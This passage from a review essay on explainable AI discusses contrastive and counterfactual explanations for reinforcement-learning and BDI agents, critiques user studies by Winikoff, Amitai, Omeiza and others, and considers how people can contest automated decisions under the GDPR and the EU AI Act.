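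Madumal and colleagues measured how well their causal graph predicts the agent's next action. It was right about 95% of the time in StarCraft II, but only 57% in a game about a walking robot, whose continuous movements the method doesn't handle well. High accuracy is reassuring, but a graph can predict an action correctly and still give the wrong reason for it. Das and colleagues instead measured how often the sentence their system retrieved agreed with the researchers' rules. The sentence would still count as correct if the agent had made three in a row by accident.

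By this standard the built-in predictions are clearly the most faithful. Lin and colleagues found that these predictions did not make their agents perform worse, although the usual objection is that they limit the agent, as Sreedharan and Kambhampati argued about forcing agents to decide with human concepts. Over ten training runs per game, the agents with built-in predictions were statistically indistinguishable from standard ones in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and did as well or better in Tug of War. The Tug of War version with 17 features won nearly every game against the opponent it trained on.

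However, this result depends on good features. The researchers also trained an agent that passed only 17 numbers between its networks, as before, but they didn't specify what the numbers should mean. It consistently failed to learn Tug of War. Basing every decision on so few numbers can therefore prevent an agent from learning, and the chosen features avoided this problem by capturing what mattered for winning. The designers could choose such features because they knew how the games ended and what earned a reward. This might be much harder in a task where experts disagree about what matters.

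Good performance doesn't show that users can understand the features, either. Lin and colleagues point out that the agent could learn from a single feature, the reward itself. The explanation would then be that one action has a higher expected reward than the other, which is what the user wanted explained.

Adding built-in predictions to an agent requires retraining it, whereas simulating outcomes works for an agent already in use. The causal graph needs a record of the agent's experience but does not restrict how the agent learns. An organisation that buys an agent may have to add explanations after training.

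### From games to bicycles and cars

All four systems explain agents in games or toy problems. Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, note that counterfactual explanations, which show a similar state in which the agent would have acted differently, had also rarely been applied outside grid worlds and Atari games. They built a software library for generating these explanations and tried it on a simulation of New York's bike-sharing scheme.

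The simulation has five docking stations. At each step, the agent chooses where to take bikes from, where to send them and how many to move, up to ten. It receives a large penalty for shortages and a tiny one for each bike it moves. Its inputs are 38 features, such as the number of bikes at each station, the weather and whether it is a holiday. A dispatcher would recognise most of these features. Developers have much less to translate when an agent's inputs already have everyday names than when it works from pixels.

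Gajcin and colleagues compared four methods on 100 decisions. All of them found a counterfactual for 99% of the decisions, but they differed in speed and realism:

| Method | Preparation | Time per explanation | Realistic states |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | 50,000 seconds | Under a millisecond | 82% |
| RACCER | None | 191 seconds | 100% |
| RACCER-Advance | None | 35 seconds | 100% |
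| RACCER-Rewind | None | 71 seconds | 100% |

GANterfactual-RL uses a network to generate altered states directly. This is fast, but nearly one in five of those states broke a basic constraint, such as a station's bike capacity. The three versions of RACCER search for states the agent could reach. RACCER-Rewind looks for a different past that would have led to another decision, and RACCER-Advance looks for a change in the future.

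The test accepted any state in which the agent would have acted differently, without asking a user for a foil. A state in which the agent moved five bikes instead of six would count, although a dispatcher asking about this decision probably wants to know why the bikes didn't go to another station. The measures are all computed from the states themselves, so they show that an explanation is possible and quick to produce, but testing whether it is useful would require dispatchers.

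Rachum and colleagues give users more say over the question by letting them define a pattern of behaviour as a number, *m*(π), which is higher the more strongly the policy π shows the pattern. For a warehouse robot that drives straight at others and swerves at the last moment, *m* could be the robot's average probability of accelerating across a fixed set of situations in which another robot is ahead. "Why does it speed up rather than slow down?" then becomes "Why is *m* high?" Three existing methods could be adapted to answer this, for instance by finding the training experiences that raised *m* the most. The researchers have built a driving simulator for such work but have not yet implemented an explanation method.

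This lets people ask about behaviour that the developers never named, if they can express it as a formula. A passenger who finds a car "pushy" would need someone to turn that into speeds and distances, and the answer would depend on whether that person understood what the passenger meant, as with the players' word "near" in Sokoban.

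## An agent that explains itself by beliefs, desires and preferences

A programmer writes the goals and plans of a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent by hand, so it doesn't need the extra layer that developers must add to make a learning agent's numerical workings readable. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Michael Winikoff describes how a BDI agent can answer "why X rather than F?" and reports a trial of the answers with people.

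A BDI program stores beliefs (facts it currently treats as true), desires (its goals) and intentions (plans it has adopted). For each goal, the programmer writes one or more plans and the conditions under which each applies. When the program starts pursuing a goal, it checks these conditions against its beliefs and adopts a plan that applies.

### The reasons people give

These terms resemble the ones people use to explain their own conduct. According to Knobe and Malle, people mostly explain intentional behaviour by reasons, which are the beliefs, desires and valuings behind an action. A valuing is an attitude such as liking one thing more than another. In their example, a man ran away because he thought there was a bear in the room, and his belief explains his running even if there was no bear. Philosophers often call this everyday way of predicting and explaining behaviour folk psychology,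 although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) distinguishes three senses of the term.

In *Why Bad Coffee?*, Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues argued for explaining autonomous systems in terms of beliefs, desires and preferences, because people see these systems as working similarly to themselves. But only these categories come from everyday life. The programmer still decides which goals and conditions the agent has and what to call them.

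### Six reasons for fetching a card

The method works on a goal-plan tree, which shows each goal with the ways of achieving it underneath. Winikoff's example is an agent that wants coffee:

- Get coffee (choose one)
  - Kitchen coffee, if a staff card is available: get a card (its own or a colleague's), go to the kitchen, get coffee
  - Office coffee, if Ann is in her office: go to the office, take a pod, get coffee
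  - Shop coffee, if the agent has money: go to the shop, pay, get coffee

Ann is out, the agent has money, and a colleague's card is available. The agent fetches its own card and gets coffee from the kitchen. The full answer to why it fetched its own card has six parts. The method collects them by going up the tree from that action and listing the goals it served, the conditions that held, the options that were unavailable, and the available options that the agent didn't choose.

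Naming a foil filters this list. Any goal that the fact and the foil share drops out, because it can't explain the difference between them. The lowest choice they share stays in, because that is where the agent chose one over the other. The conditions for earlier actions also drop out, on the assumption that the user is asking about the first action that surprised them.

| Part of the full answer | Kind | Rather than borrow a colleague's card? | Rather than go to the shop? |
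|---|---|---|---|
| I wanted kitchen coffee | Desire | | Kept |
| I had my own card | Belief | Kept | Kept |
| A staff card was available | Belief | | Kept |
| Ann was not in her office | Belief | | Kept |
| I prefer using my card to borrowing a colleague's | Preference | Kept | Kept |
| I prefer kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Preference | | Kept |

Winikoff works out the two-part answer about the colleague's card. The last column comes from applying his rules to the shop, where the filter removes nothing. The user learns that Ann was out and that the agent would rather not borrow a card, but neither fact is relevant to the shop. The filter depends on the foil's position in the tree, so it works well for close alternatives but poorly for distant ones.

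Even the two-part answer is too long under Lipton's test, because only the preference distinguishes the agent's choice from the foil. "I had my own card" has a counterpart in the foil, since a colleague's card was also available.

The preference is also the part of the answer with the weakest basis. The program did check its beliefs about cards, so those parts give the agent's actual reasons, as Langley requires. But the method infers preferences from the choice itself. If the agent had two options and took one, the answer will include a preference for that option, even if the agent chose at random. Winikoff notes that a programmer can add values to the tree, which would let the agent explain why it ranked one option higher.

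### When the asker names no foil

If the user only asks "why did you fetch your own card?", the method considers every valid foil and combines the answers:

answer(X) = answer(X, f₁) ∪ answer(X, f₂) ∪ …

A foil is valid if the tree contains a choice where one option could start with X and another with the foil. The coffee agent could have borrowed a card, gone to Ann's office or gone to the shop. The answers for the office and the shop each contain all six parts, so the combined answer does too. Combining the answers is cautious, since it never leaves out a reason that the user's foil would have kept, but in this example the contrastive method doesn't benefit the user.

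Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, treat the foil simply as the action not happening. Their program schedules nurses. If a user asks why Zelda has 3 February off, it makes a new schedule in which she works that day, and reports that this breaks a rule about her preferred day off. The answer is short, but the program decides what else changes. When the user asks why Howard doesn't have a certain day shift, the program moves his colleague Yanni to nights against her preference, and notes that other schedules might break other rules. Five of the 12 people in a survey wanted more information than the program gave.

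The alternative is to find out what the user has in mind. *Ex-Plan* (Davies and Esfandiari) has the user state the foil, then reconstructs the decision from the agent's plans and a record of what it did. *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue* (Dennis and Oren, 2021) has the person and the agent gradually reveal their versions of events until they find where the two differ. This could help a user who is mistaken about an earlier event and so wouldn't know which foil to name.

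### A thousand random trees

A contrastive answer is never longer than the full one, because naming a foil can only remove parts. To measure how much shorter contrastive answers are, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees and compared the two answers for every action and every valid foil. Each tree had at least 20 nodes and up to five levels, with two to five branches under each goal. He based these numbers on a published tree with 22 nodes.

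The typical contrastive answer stopped growing once the full answer had more than about ten parts, while full answers went on to around 25 parts. This is probably because a full answer includes the conditions for earlier actions, which accumulate over the plan, whereas a contrastive answer includes only those for the action in question. The trees' limit of five levels also restricts how many goals and choices a contrastive answer can draw on, so contrastive answers might keep growing for longer in deeper trees.

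The simulation counted every valid foil equally. In the coffee example, the answer has two parts for one foil and six for the other two, so how much shorter the explanations are in practice depends on which foils people ask about.

### Pancakes and a rescue drone

Winikoff collected 161 responses online for the trial with people. He excluded 30 people who failed at least one attention check, such as a question about whether the system could hypnotise mice with its eyes. He also excluded 27 whose answers to two sets of questions about trust were inconsistent, which left 104. The second exclusion is a little risky because trust was one of the main outcomes. If one kind of explanation made people's trust ratings less consistent, removing those people could distort the comparison.

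Participants read about three actions by a robot making pancakes and three by a drone helping with search and rescue. One group saw full explanations, another saw contrastive ones, and a third saw none. Judging by the published averages, these groups had 35, 34 and 35 people respectively. At the end, everyone compared the full and contrastive explanations for all six actions and said which they preferred.

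| Action | Contrastive explanation | Which explanation people preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Robot takes ingredients from the cupboard | They are all at home | Contrastive |
| Robot mixes by hand | It has no mixer | Contrastive |
| Robot flips a pancake with a spatula | It has a spatula | Full |
| Drone with a low battery flies towards a charging station | It wasn't at the station, so it couldn't charge yet | Full |
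| Drone hands over supplies | It is with the responder and still has the supplies | No clear preference |
| Drone flies towards the depot | It has no supplies and isn't at the depot | Split into two camps |

Participants' ratings of the quality of the explanations and the level of detail didn't differ significantly between the two kinds. Trust did. These are the median scores out of 5:

| | Contrastive | Full | None |
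|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.33 |
| Rescue drone | 3.67 | 3.17 | 3.5 |

Contrastive explanations led to significantly more trust than full ones, with p-values of 0.009 for the robot and 0.042 for the drone. Each score averages six ratings, so the gap of 0.5 amounts to three points spread over six questions. Neither kind of explanation differed significantly from no explanation. (The paper swaps the two medians for full explanations in the passage that compares them with no explanation, but they are the lowest in their row either way.)

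In the first two scenarios, people who saw contrastive explanations were also more confident than those who saw full ones that the robot had acted correctly. They rated their own understanding higher in only one of the six scenarios (p = 0.041). That result is weak evidence, because if the explanations had made no difference and the six tests were independent, there would be about a 26% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05.

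### When an explanation makes people less sure

In two scenarios, the spatula and the charging station, people were less confident that the system had done the right thing when they got a full explanation than when they got none. These were also the two scenarios in which participants preferred the full explanation, so a designer who gave people the explanation they asked for would have made them less confident in the system's decision.

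Winikoff suggests that explanations may reduce confidence if they are too long or complex. Length alone doesn't fit the results well, because the full explanations in these two scenarios had four parts each, while those for the last two drone scenarios had about seven and didn't reduce confidence. He also cites Kaptein and colleagues, who found that people were less likely to follow a health program's advice when it came with explanations. They suspected that the explanations told people what they already knew.

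That suspicion fits this trial too. Participants had already read in the scenario descriptions that the robot had a spatula or lacked a mixer, and that the drone's battery was low. Those who saw no explanation could still work out the reason, so the explanations had little to add. They might help someone more if that person saw a drone turn away and didn't know its battery was low.

The full explanations in the last two scenarios also contain a mistake. They say that the drone's task was to guide the responder, but the published scenarios say that it had accepted a request to deliver supplies. The contrastive explanations don't mention the task. The mistake, rather than the length of the explanations, may therefore account for part of the drone's lower trust score in the full group.

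### An answer to somebody else's question

Winikoff attributes the split in preferences to contrastive answers disappointing people who had a different foil in mind. In the spatula example, the system's foil was flipping the pancake by tossing it. "I have a spatula" explains why the robot didn't toss the pancake, but not why it flipped it at that moment, because the filter had removed the fact that the first side was ready.

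The charging station may be an even better example. The contrastive explanation gave participants the reason the drone flew towards the station instead of charging its battery. Few people would expect a drone to charge before it reaches a charger. They would more likely wonder why it was leaving just after agreeing to guide a responder. The low battery answers that question, but the filter had removed it from the explanation.

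Only two of the six contrastive explanations, this one and the one about handing over supplies, stated their foil. Naming a foil lets people see which question the system is answering, but it doesn't help much if nobody would ask that question. Winikoff's suggestion about mismatched foils is plausible but untested, because participants weren't asked what they had expected. To test it directly, researchers could ask participants this first, then give some an explanation that uses their own foil and others one that uses a different foil.

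The mixed preferences may also be due to what the explanations contained. In an earlier survey, reported in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, Winikoff and Sidorenko found that people were particularly likely to prefer explanations that included valuings, and that single-factor explanations were too short. Four of the six contrastive explanations in the 2026 trial gave a single factor, and none of the explanations of either kind included a preference. So the trial provides little evidence about answers like "I prefer using my card to borrowing a colleague's", which are the most distinctive the method can produce.

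### Trust in a system that is always right

Winikoff counts higher trust as a success because the two systems were trustworthy. Every action in the trial was sensible, so people who trusted the system more judged it more accurately. But the trial can't show whether contrastive explanations would help people notice a bad action.

Suppose people accept 80% of a system's right actions and 40% of its wrong ones. If the system is right half the time, they judge 70% of its actions correctly. If an explanation raises those acceptance rates to 90% and 70%, people trust the system more but judge only 60% of its actions correctly. A trial with no wrong actions would record only the rise from 80% to 90%.

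The ratings of understanding have a similar problem, because participants rated themselves and never had to use what they understood. Winikoff cites a driving study by Omeiza and colleagues in which contrastive explanations helped people assign accountability for collisions, but his trial had no comparable task.

Tests with such tasks have had mixed results. *ACTER* (2024) cites earlier research on classifiers in which counterfactual explanations could increase false confidence. In its own study, 60 people saw explanations of an agent's crashes. One group learned which earlier action to change and what the agent should have done instead, and the other learned only which action to change. When both groups then diagnosed further crashes without help, the first did no better than the second. The altered game screens in *GANterfactual-RL* had helped people recognise agents' strategies, but they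 didn't help people choose the right agent for a given task.

### The explanation people liked least

Winikoff points out that Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, also found a difference between what people prefer and what is effective. But Winikoff judges effectiveness mostly by increased trust, while Amitai and colleagues judged it by correct answers.

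The researchers trained three agents to drive on a simulated motorway. Each agent earned rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane, but in different proportions. Participants watched an agent drive and judged which of two goals it prioritised, such as speed or changing lanes. Because the researchers had set the rewards, they knew the right answers.

The first kind of explanation was a video of the agent's choice alongside its second-best option. To show the second-best option, the system forced the agent to take that action once and then let it drive as usual for seven steps. The second kind was the reward bars that Anderson and colleagues had also tested, and the third combined the two.

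| Explanation | Correct answers when each person saw one kind (115 people) | Correct answers when each person saw all three (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Clips of the agent driving, with no explanation | 31% | Not tested |
| Video of the alternative | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Video and bars | 64% | 63% |

The combination was clearly the most effective in both studies. Participants in the second study always saw it last, so practice may have helped, but that can't explain the result of the first study. But of the 49 people who saw all three kinds, 26 ranked the combination last and 28 ranked the video on its own first. One participant found the combination "too confusing". Satisfaction ratings were also a poor guide to effectiveness. In the first study, the people who saw no explanation gave the highest average rating and had the fewest correct answers, although the differences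 in satisfaction weren't significant.

It's less clear that the video or the bars helped much alone. Amitai and colleagues say that both did better than guessing, but all four of these scores are below the 50% expected from guessing between two options. They could be better than guessing only if participants had a third option, such as saying that the agent cared equally about both.

The system also chose the foil. Amitai and colleagues assume that the agent's second-best action is the most relevant foil, and often the most informative one for people who aren't experts. But the action the agent came closest to choosing may not be the one the person watching expected. They suggest a future version could let users choose the foil. A single different action may also make little visible difference if the agent can quickly return to its original course, so they propose making the agent take a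 whole sequence of different actions. A user who asks why the car didn't stay in the right-hand lane probably has such a sequence in mind.

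## From understanding a decision to contesting it

In the earlier example, a delivery robot took the five-minute courtyard route to a laboratory, and the system explained that the door to the three-minute corridor was locked. Suppose the caretaker unlocked that door an hour ago, and the technician waiting for the parcel knows it. She understands the decision and has a good reason to object to it, but to get it changed she needs things the explanation doesn't provide.

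### What contesting needs besides an explanation

To contest a decision, a user needs a ground for her objection, a way to state it, someone or something able to act on it, and a reply. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, found a similar sequence in 65 submissions about the Australian government's proposed AI ethics framework. In the sequence they describe, a person learns of the decision and the right to challenge it, gets an explanation, requests a review and receives the outcome, which they may be able to challenge in turn.

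The submissions discussed at length who should review decisions, but none described in any detail how a person would request a review. Most came from academics and companies, so they are better evidence of what organisations think should happen than of what happens to people who object. On people's actual experiences, Lyons and colleagues cite a survey of 519 social media users by Myers West. Of the 230 who had appealed against a moderation decision, many had difficulty, such as a lack of instructions or no response.

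Contesting also differs from what some researchers call recourse, which means getting a different decision by changing the inputs. Recourse assumes that the decision was correct. Suppose the technician learns that the robot would use the corridor if the door were unlocked. She might go to unlock it and find it already unlocked. She then needs a way to tell the system that it is wrong about the door.

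In *Contestable AI by Design*, Alfrink (2022) treats explanations as one of five features of a contestable system, along with built-in safeguards, interactive controls, ways to request an intervention, and tools for scrutiny. Alfrink also distinguishes the person affected by a decision from the person who controls the system. The robot's route affects the technician, but somebody else probably supervises the robot, so she may have to ask that person to redirect it.

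Most of the Australian submissions treated contesting as a step after a decision, like an appeal. For a sequence of actions, that may be too late. After *t* minutes on the courtyard route, the robot needs 5 − *t* more minutes to finish, or *t* + 3 to turn back and take the corridor. The two are equal when *t* = 1, so even a valid objection can speed up this delivery only if it takes effect within the first minute.

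A challenge that comes too late to change one delivery can still correct the map for the next, if somebody uses it that way. Lyons and colleagues describe an Australian system, now known as robo-debt, that matched welfare payments with tax returns and automatically demanded repayments. A tribunal overturned some people's debts, but the government kept using the system until a class action forced it to concede that the system was unlawful. An appeals process that corrects only the case being appealed can leave everyone who didn't appeal with the same mistake.

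### Where the words get in the way

A mismatch between the robot's terms and the technician's can stop her at any point in contesting a decision. Suppose the robot's map consists of numbered links, and the explanation is "link 14 is unavailable". She knows that the door is unlocked, which would refute the decision, but she doesn't know that link 14 runs through that door, so she can't recognise that she has grounds to object.

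Even when an explanation uses everyday words, the user and the system may mean different things by them. If the explanation is "the corridor door isn't open", the technician will reply that it is, meaning that it is unlocked. In the robot's map, a door is open only if it is standing open, because the robot has no arm to push it with, so both statements can be true. If the system accepts her correction, it will send the robot to a closed door. If it rejects the correction, she will think it has ignored her. To represent what she knows, the system may need a separate concept for "unlocked", which somebody would have to teach it.

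Her objection also has to reach someone who can act on it. The operator may be able to redirect the robot but not edit the map. The caretaker controls the door but not the robot, and the developer who decided what "open" means in the map may never have seen the building. One Australian submission argued that accountability should rest with those "with the power to do something about the problem". Here three people each hold part of that power, and they use different vocabularies. If the operator's screen lists only link numbers, someone has to work out which link the complaint is about.

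The reply can fail in the same way. The technician can't tell from "Link 14 status confirmed" whether anyone considered her objection. If the reply is "The door is unlocked but closed, and the robot can't push it open," she learns why the objection failed and that she could prop the door open. She can also check and dispute this new claim.

Some people affected by a decision may never receive an explanation. A wheelchair user whose path the robot blocks in the courtyard has at least as much reason to object as the technician, but isn't the robot's user. Several of the submissions that Lyons and colleagues analysed included calls to let other people or groups contest a decision on an affected person's behalf.

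### Objecting to a fact, a cost or a goal

People who dislike the same route may disagree with quite different parts of the decision:

| Objection | What it disputes | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| "The door is open" | A fact in the robot's model | Checking the door |
| "That delay doesn't matter" | The cost the robot gives to time | Deciding whose priorities count |
| "It should have gone to the cold store" | The goal | Asking whoever is responsible for the task |

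An objection to a fact is the easiest kind to resolve, once everyone agrees on what the words mean. The system corrects the fact and plans again. The decision may still stand, for instance if the corridor is so crowded at lunchtime that going through it would take six minutes. A good reply would then tell the technician that she was right about the door, but that avoiding the corridor was still the right decision.

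Now suppose that the corridor door really is locked and it is raining. The courtyard route includes two minutes outdoors, and there is a nine-minute detour that stays indoors. The robot chooses the route with the lower value of

*a* × total minutes + *b* × minutes outdoors

With *a* and *b* both equal to 1, the courtyard has a cost of 7 and the detour has a cost of 9. The technician objects that the delay doesn't matter, because she will be in a meeting until noon. The detour becomes the better route when 9*a* < 5*a* + 2*b*, or *a* < *b*/2, so her objection succeeds even if time has some value, as long as it counts for less than half as much as keeping the parcel dry.

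Nobody can settle this by checking a door. It isn't entirely up to the technician either, because the extra four minutes may delay the next person's delivery. A planner could give her a revised route, as RADAR-X does for the fire chief, but the system then needs a rule about whose time she may use.

The mismatch can be greater here than with the door, because many planners store a single cost for each link, which may already combine time, energy and risk. The technician then has no separate *a* to dispute. She could tell the robot to avoid the courtyard, which would keep this parcel dry, but if the instruction stayed in place, the robot would also make the long detour on a sunny day.

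An objection to a robot's goal is easy to mistake for a question about its route. Suppose the technician asks, "Why didn't it go past the cold store?" The system answers that this route would have taken two minutes longer. That is true, but she meant that the parcel contains samples and should have been left there. A plan and its foil normally share the same goal, so comparing them correctly can still fail to reveal that the robot is doing the wrong job. Chakraborti and colleagues allow explanations to correct goals, but their method changes the user's idea of the goal rather than the robot's goal.

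### Working out who broke a rule

A person must recognise that a decision broke a rule before they can object to it on that basis. Omeiza, Webb and colleagues concluded in *Towards Accountability* that contrastive explanations can help people recognise such violations in automated driving. Omeiza (2022) describes the experiment in detail in *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving*.

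The 101 participants, all living in the UK, looked at sequences of pictures of a self-driving car in traffic. In some scenarios everyone followed the rules. The rest showed near misses, collisions or encounters with an emergency vehicle. The cars drove on the right and some of the road signs were invented, so that participants couldn't rely on what they knew about British roads. Each participant saw one of four kinds of explanation:

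- "Why" explanations gave a reason for what the car did.
- "Why not" explanations gave a reason why it didn't do something else.
- "What if" explanations described the outcome of an action.
- "What" explanations described what the car was doing without giving a reason.

Participants then took a quiz of 30 questions with four possible answers each. Ten questions tested accountability by having them identify who had or hadn't broken a road rule. In another ten, they predicted what the car would do next, and in the remaining ten they chose the statement that best fitted a situation. They also rated the explanations on a scale of 1 to 5.

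| Explanation | Participants | Average quiz score out of 30 | Average rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why not | 24 | 20.2 | 3.34 |
| Why | 27 | 17.8 | 3.83 |
| What | 26 | 16.1 | 2.83 |
| What if | 24 | 15.5 | 3.25 |

The "why not" group did significantly better on the ten accountability questions than each of the other groups, including the "why" group (p = 0.007). Omeiza doesn't give the groups' average scores on these questions, so it is hard to tell how large the advantage was.

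The results for understanding are more mixed. Omeiza reports no significant difference in total score between the "why not" and "why" groups. The "why not" group was better at predicting the car's next action (p = 0.04) and did better on the emergency scenarios, but the "why" group scored highest on assessing situations. "Why not" explanations led to the highest score in every type of scenario except near misses. Omeiza takes the results as a whole as evidence that contrastive explanations improve understanding. That is defensible, but the advantage over a plain "why" is clearer for accountability.

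The advantage of the "why not" explanations may come from the rules they stated rather than from the contrast. For near misses and collisions, the "why not" template had the writer "emphatically state" the relevant rule, while the "why" template had the writer name the offence. In one example, a car pulls out of a side road, and the "why not" explanation ends with the general rule that vehicles on a side road must yield to those on the main road. A reader can apply that rule at the next junction. In the emergency scenarios, however, the two templates called for the same content and the "why not" group still did better, so the contrast may have helped too.

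The more serious limitation for contesting decisions is that the self-driving car never broke a rule. Omeiza's scenario definitions attributed the violations to other road users, and the template for "why not" explanations of collisions included the instruction "state why you are right". Participants learned to assign blame only from cases where the car was in the right, so the study can't show whether they would have noticed if it had been at fault. A passenger would need to notice this to contest the car's driving.

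Participants also rated the "why" explanations significantly higher than the "why not" ones (p = 0.048), although the "why not" explanations prepared them better for the accountability questions. Amitai and colleagues likewise found in their motorway study that the explanations people liked best were not the ones that helped them most.

### What European law requires

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerns what people are entitled to know before they contest an automated decision. A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract for €10 a month after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she wasn't creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The Austrian court that referred the case saw clear signs that this information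 was false, because the score she received showed very good credit.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that this right entitled CK to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The court held that the right's main purpose is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision.

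The GDPR requires the explanation to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, and written in clear and plain language. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) adds that people must be able to understand which of their data the system used and how. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must disclose it to a court or the data protection authority, which then decides how much the person may see.

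An explanation in plain language may still not use a person's own concepts. "Creditworthiness" is a plain word, but CK might think about whether she has always paid her bills. If the agency's data included her address but not her payment history, even a clear explanation could leave her unable to make the argument she cares about. The judgment does not require the agency to add a concept to its assessment just because a customer thinks it is relevant.

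The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell someone to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. Lyons and colleagues cite an earlier argument that such explanations, called counterfactuals, are unlikely to provide enough information for a challenge in court. If CK learned that a different address would have improved her score, she could object to that, but she still wouldn't know why the address counted. She could also be left with the impression that her address was what needed to change.

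The judgment concerns a credit assessment rather than a series of actions, and the Court was referring to steps in a calculation when it rejected a description of every step as an explanation. A log of every turn a robot made would probably fail for the same reason, but the Court didn't have to consider how to explain a choice that makes sense only because of what comes later. The right also covers only decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, so it is unlikely to apply to a misrouted parcel.

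Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* lets people demand "clear and meaningful explanations" when an organisation makes a decision based on output from certain high-risk AI systems. The explanations must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the guide *EU AI Act Article 86*, it applies even when a human makes the final decision, unlike the GDPR's rules on wholly automated decisions.

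Article 86 requires a clear explanation but, like the GDPR, does not require it to be in the person's own terms. It also gives people no right to have the decision reconsidered, whereas the GDPR, for the decisions it covers, includes the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. Like the GDPR, Article 86 is unlikely to apply to delivery routes. A program that schedules nurses' work might be more likely to qualify, since the Act's list of high-risk uses includes employment, but that would depend on the details of the program.

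The 2026 amendments known as the Digital Omnibus have made it less clear when Article 86 applies. An online copy of the provision from before the amendments, *Article 86*, gives 2 August 2026. The amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. But provisions that were not postponed still apply from August 2026, as *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains.

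Article 86 may well be one of these. The European Commission's original proposal, quoted in William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025), postponed three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. On that reading, the right to an explanation has existed since 2 August 2026. But it applies only to decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed, so the right might have little practical effect until December 2027. It would be unwise to treat either date as settled.

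### Explanations that discourage objections

A clear explanation in familiar terms could also lead people to drop a valid objection. A technician who hadn't spoken to the caretaker would probably accept "The door is locked" because it sounds plausible. Lyons and colleagues warn that an organisation could in theory shape an explanation to make a challenge less likely, though they offer no evidence that any has done so. The incentive is obvious, since the organisation that writes the explanation would often have to deal with the objection.

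Before seeing the explanations in Omeiza's study, one participant didn't understand how self-driving cars could react quickly enough in an emergency. Afterwards, the participant wrote that the explanations were very clear and that seeing the reasoning "has reassured me somewhat". But the explanations gave reasons for the car's actions, which don't show how fast it can brake, so a sensible worry had weakened without being answered.

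This was one person out of 101, and the overall results suggest the opposite. Participants' average ratings of self-driving cars mostly fell after they saw the scenarios, and the differences between the four kinds of explanation weren't significant. One participant noted that the car mostly followed the rules but still had a collision, and expected better. CK wasn't persuaded by a favourable score either, because the phone company had refused her a contract. Explanations may be least able to silence people who can see a bad outcome for themselves, unlike the technician waiting for a parcel, who sees only that it is a little late.

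One reply is that withholding explanations would be worse. People who are given no reason for a decision have only their dissatisfaction as grounds for contesting it, and many may not suspect a mistake. Lyons and colleagues cite Waldman's observation that people often see technology as more objective than human judgement, and that this view protects technology from criticism. These are good reasons to give explanations, but they don't establish that any particular explanation is safe.

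A better remedy is to include details that would help the person find an error. "The door was locked when the robot last checked, at seven this morning" is only slightly longer than "the door is locked", and a technician who knows that the caretaker arrives at eight would see at once that the door may since have been unlocked. However, a method designed to give the shortest contrastive answer may remove the details that make an explanation easy to challenge. In this case it would leave out the time of the check, because the time doesn't explain the difference between the corridor and the courtyard.

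It also helps to have checks that don't depend on the affected person suspecting an error. Several Australian submissions argued that people harmed by a decision shouldn't have to discover every error themselves, and called for independent oversight and auditing. The Court's ruling on trade secrets serves a similar purpose, because a judge can see information that the company keeps from the customer. But an auditor who checks the robot's map once a year won't know that someone unlocked a door this morning, so the technician's objection would still be needed.

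### Counting successful challenges

The user studies by Sreedharan, Krarup, Fouilhé, Winikoff and their colleagues measured outcomes such as preference, satisfaction, performance and trust. None counted how many valid objections changed a decision. Omeiza's quiz came closer by testing whether people could identify a violation, but a correct answer had no effect on the car.

An experiment could show people a series of robot deliveries, some based on planted errors such as an outdated fact about a door. Participants would need enough information to detect the errors and be free to describe them in their own words. The researchers would then count how many bad routes changed after an objection and how many good ones did. Both numbers are necessary because a system that accepted every objection would correct every bad route people objected to, but would also spoil good ones. Comparing people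 who saw an explanation with people who saw none would show whether explanations discourage valid objections.

Whether a valid objection succeeds would probably depend on more than the explanation. Suppose a person with a valid objection must recognise their ground for it, state it in a form the system accepts, get it to someone able to act, and receive a correct decision and a reply. If 80% of those who reach each step complete it, only 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of valid objections would succeed. An explanation that let everyone recognise their ground would raise this to about 51%, and the rest would still fail at one of the later steps.
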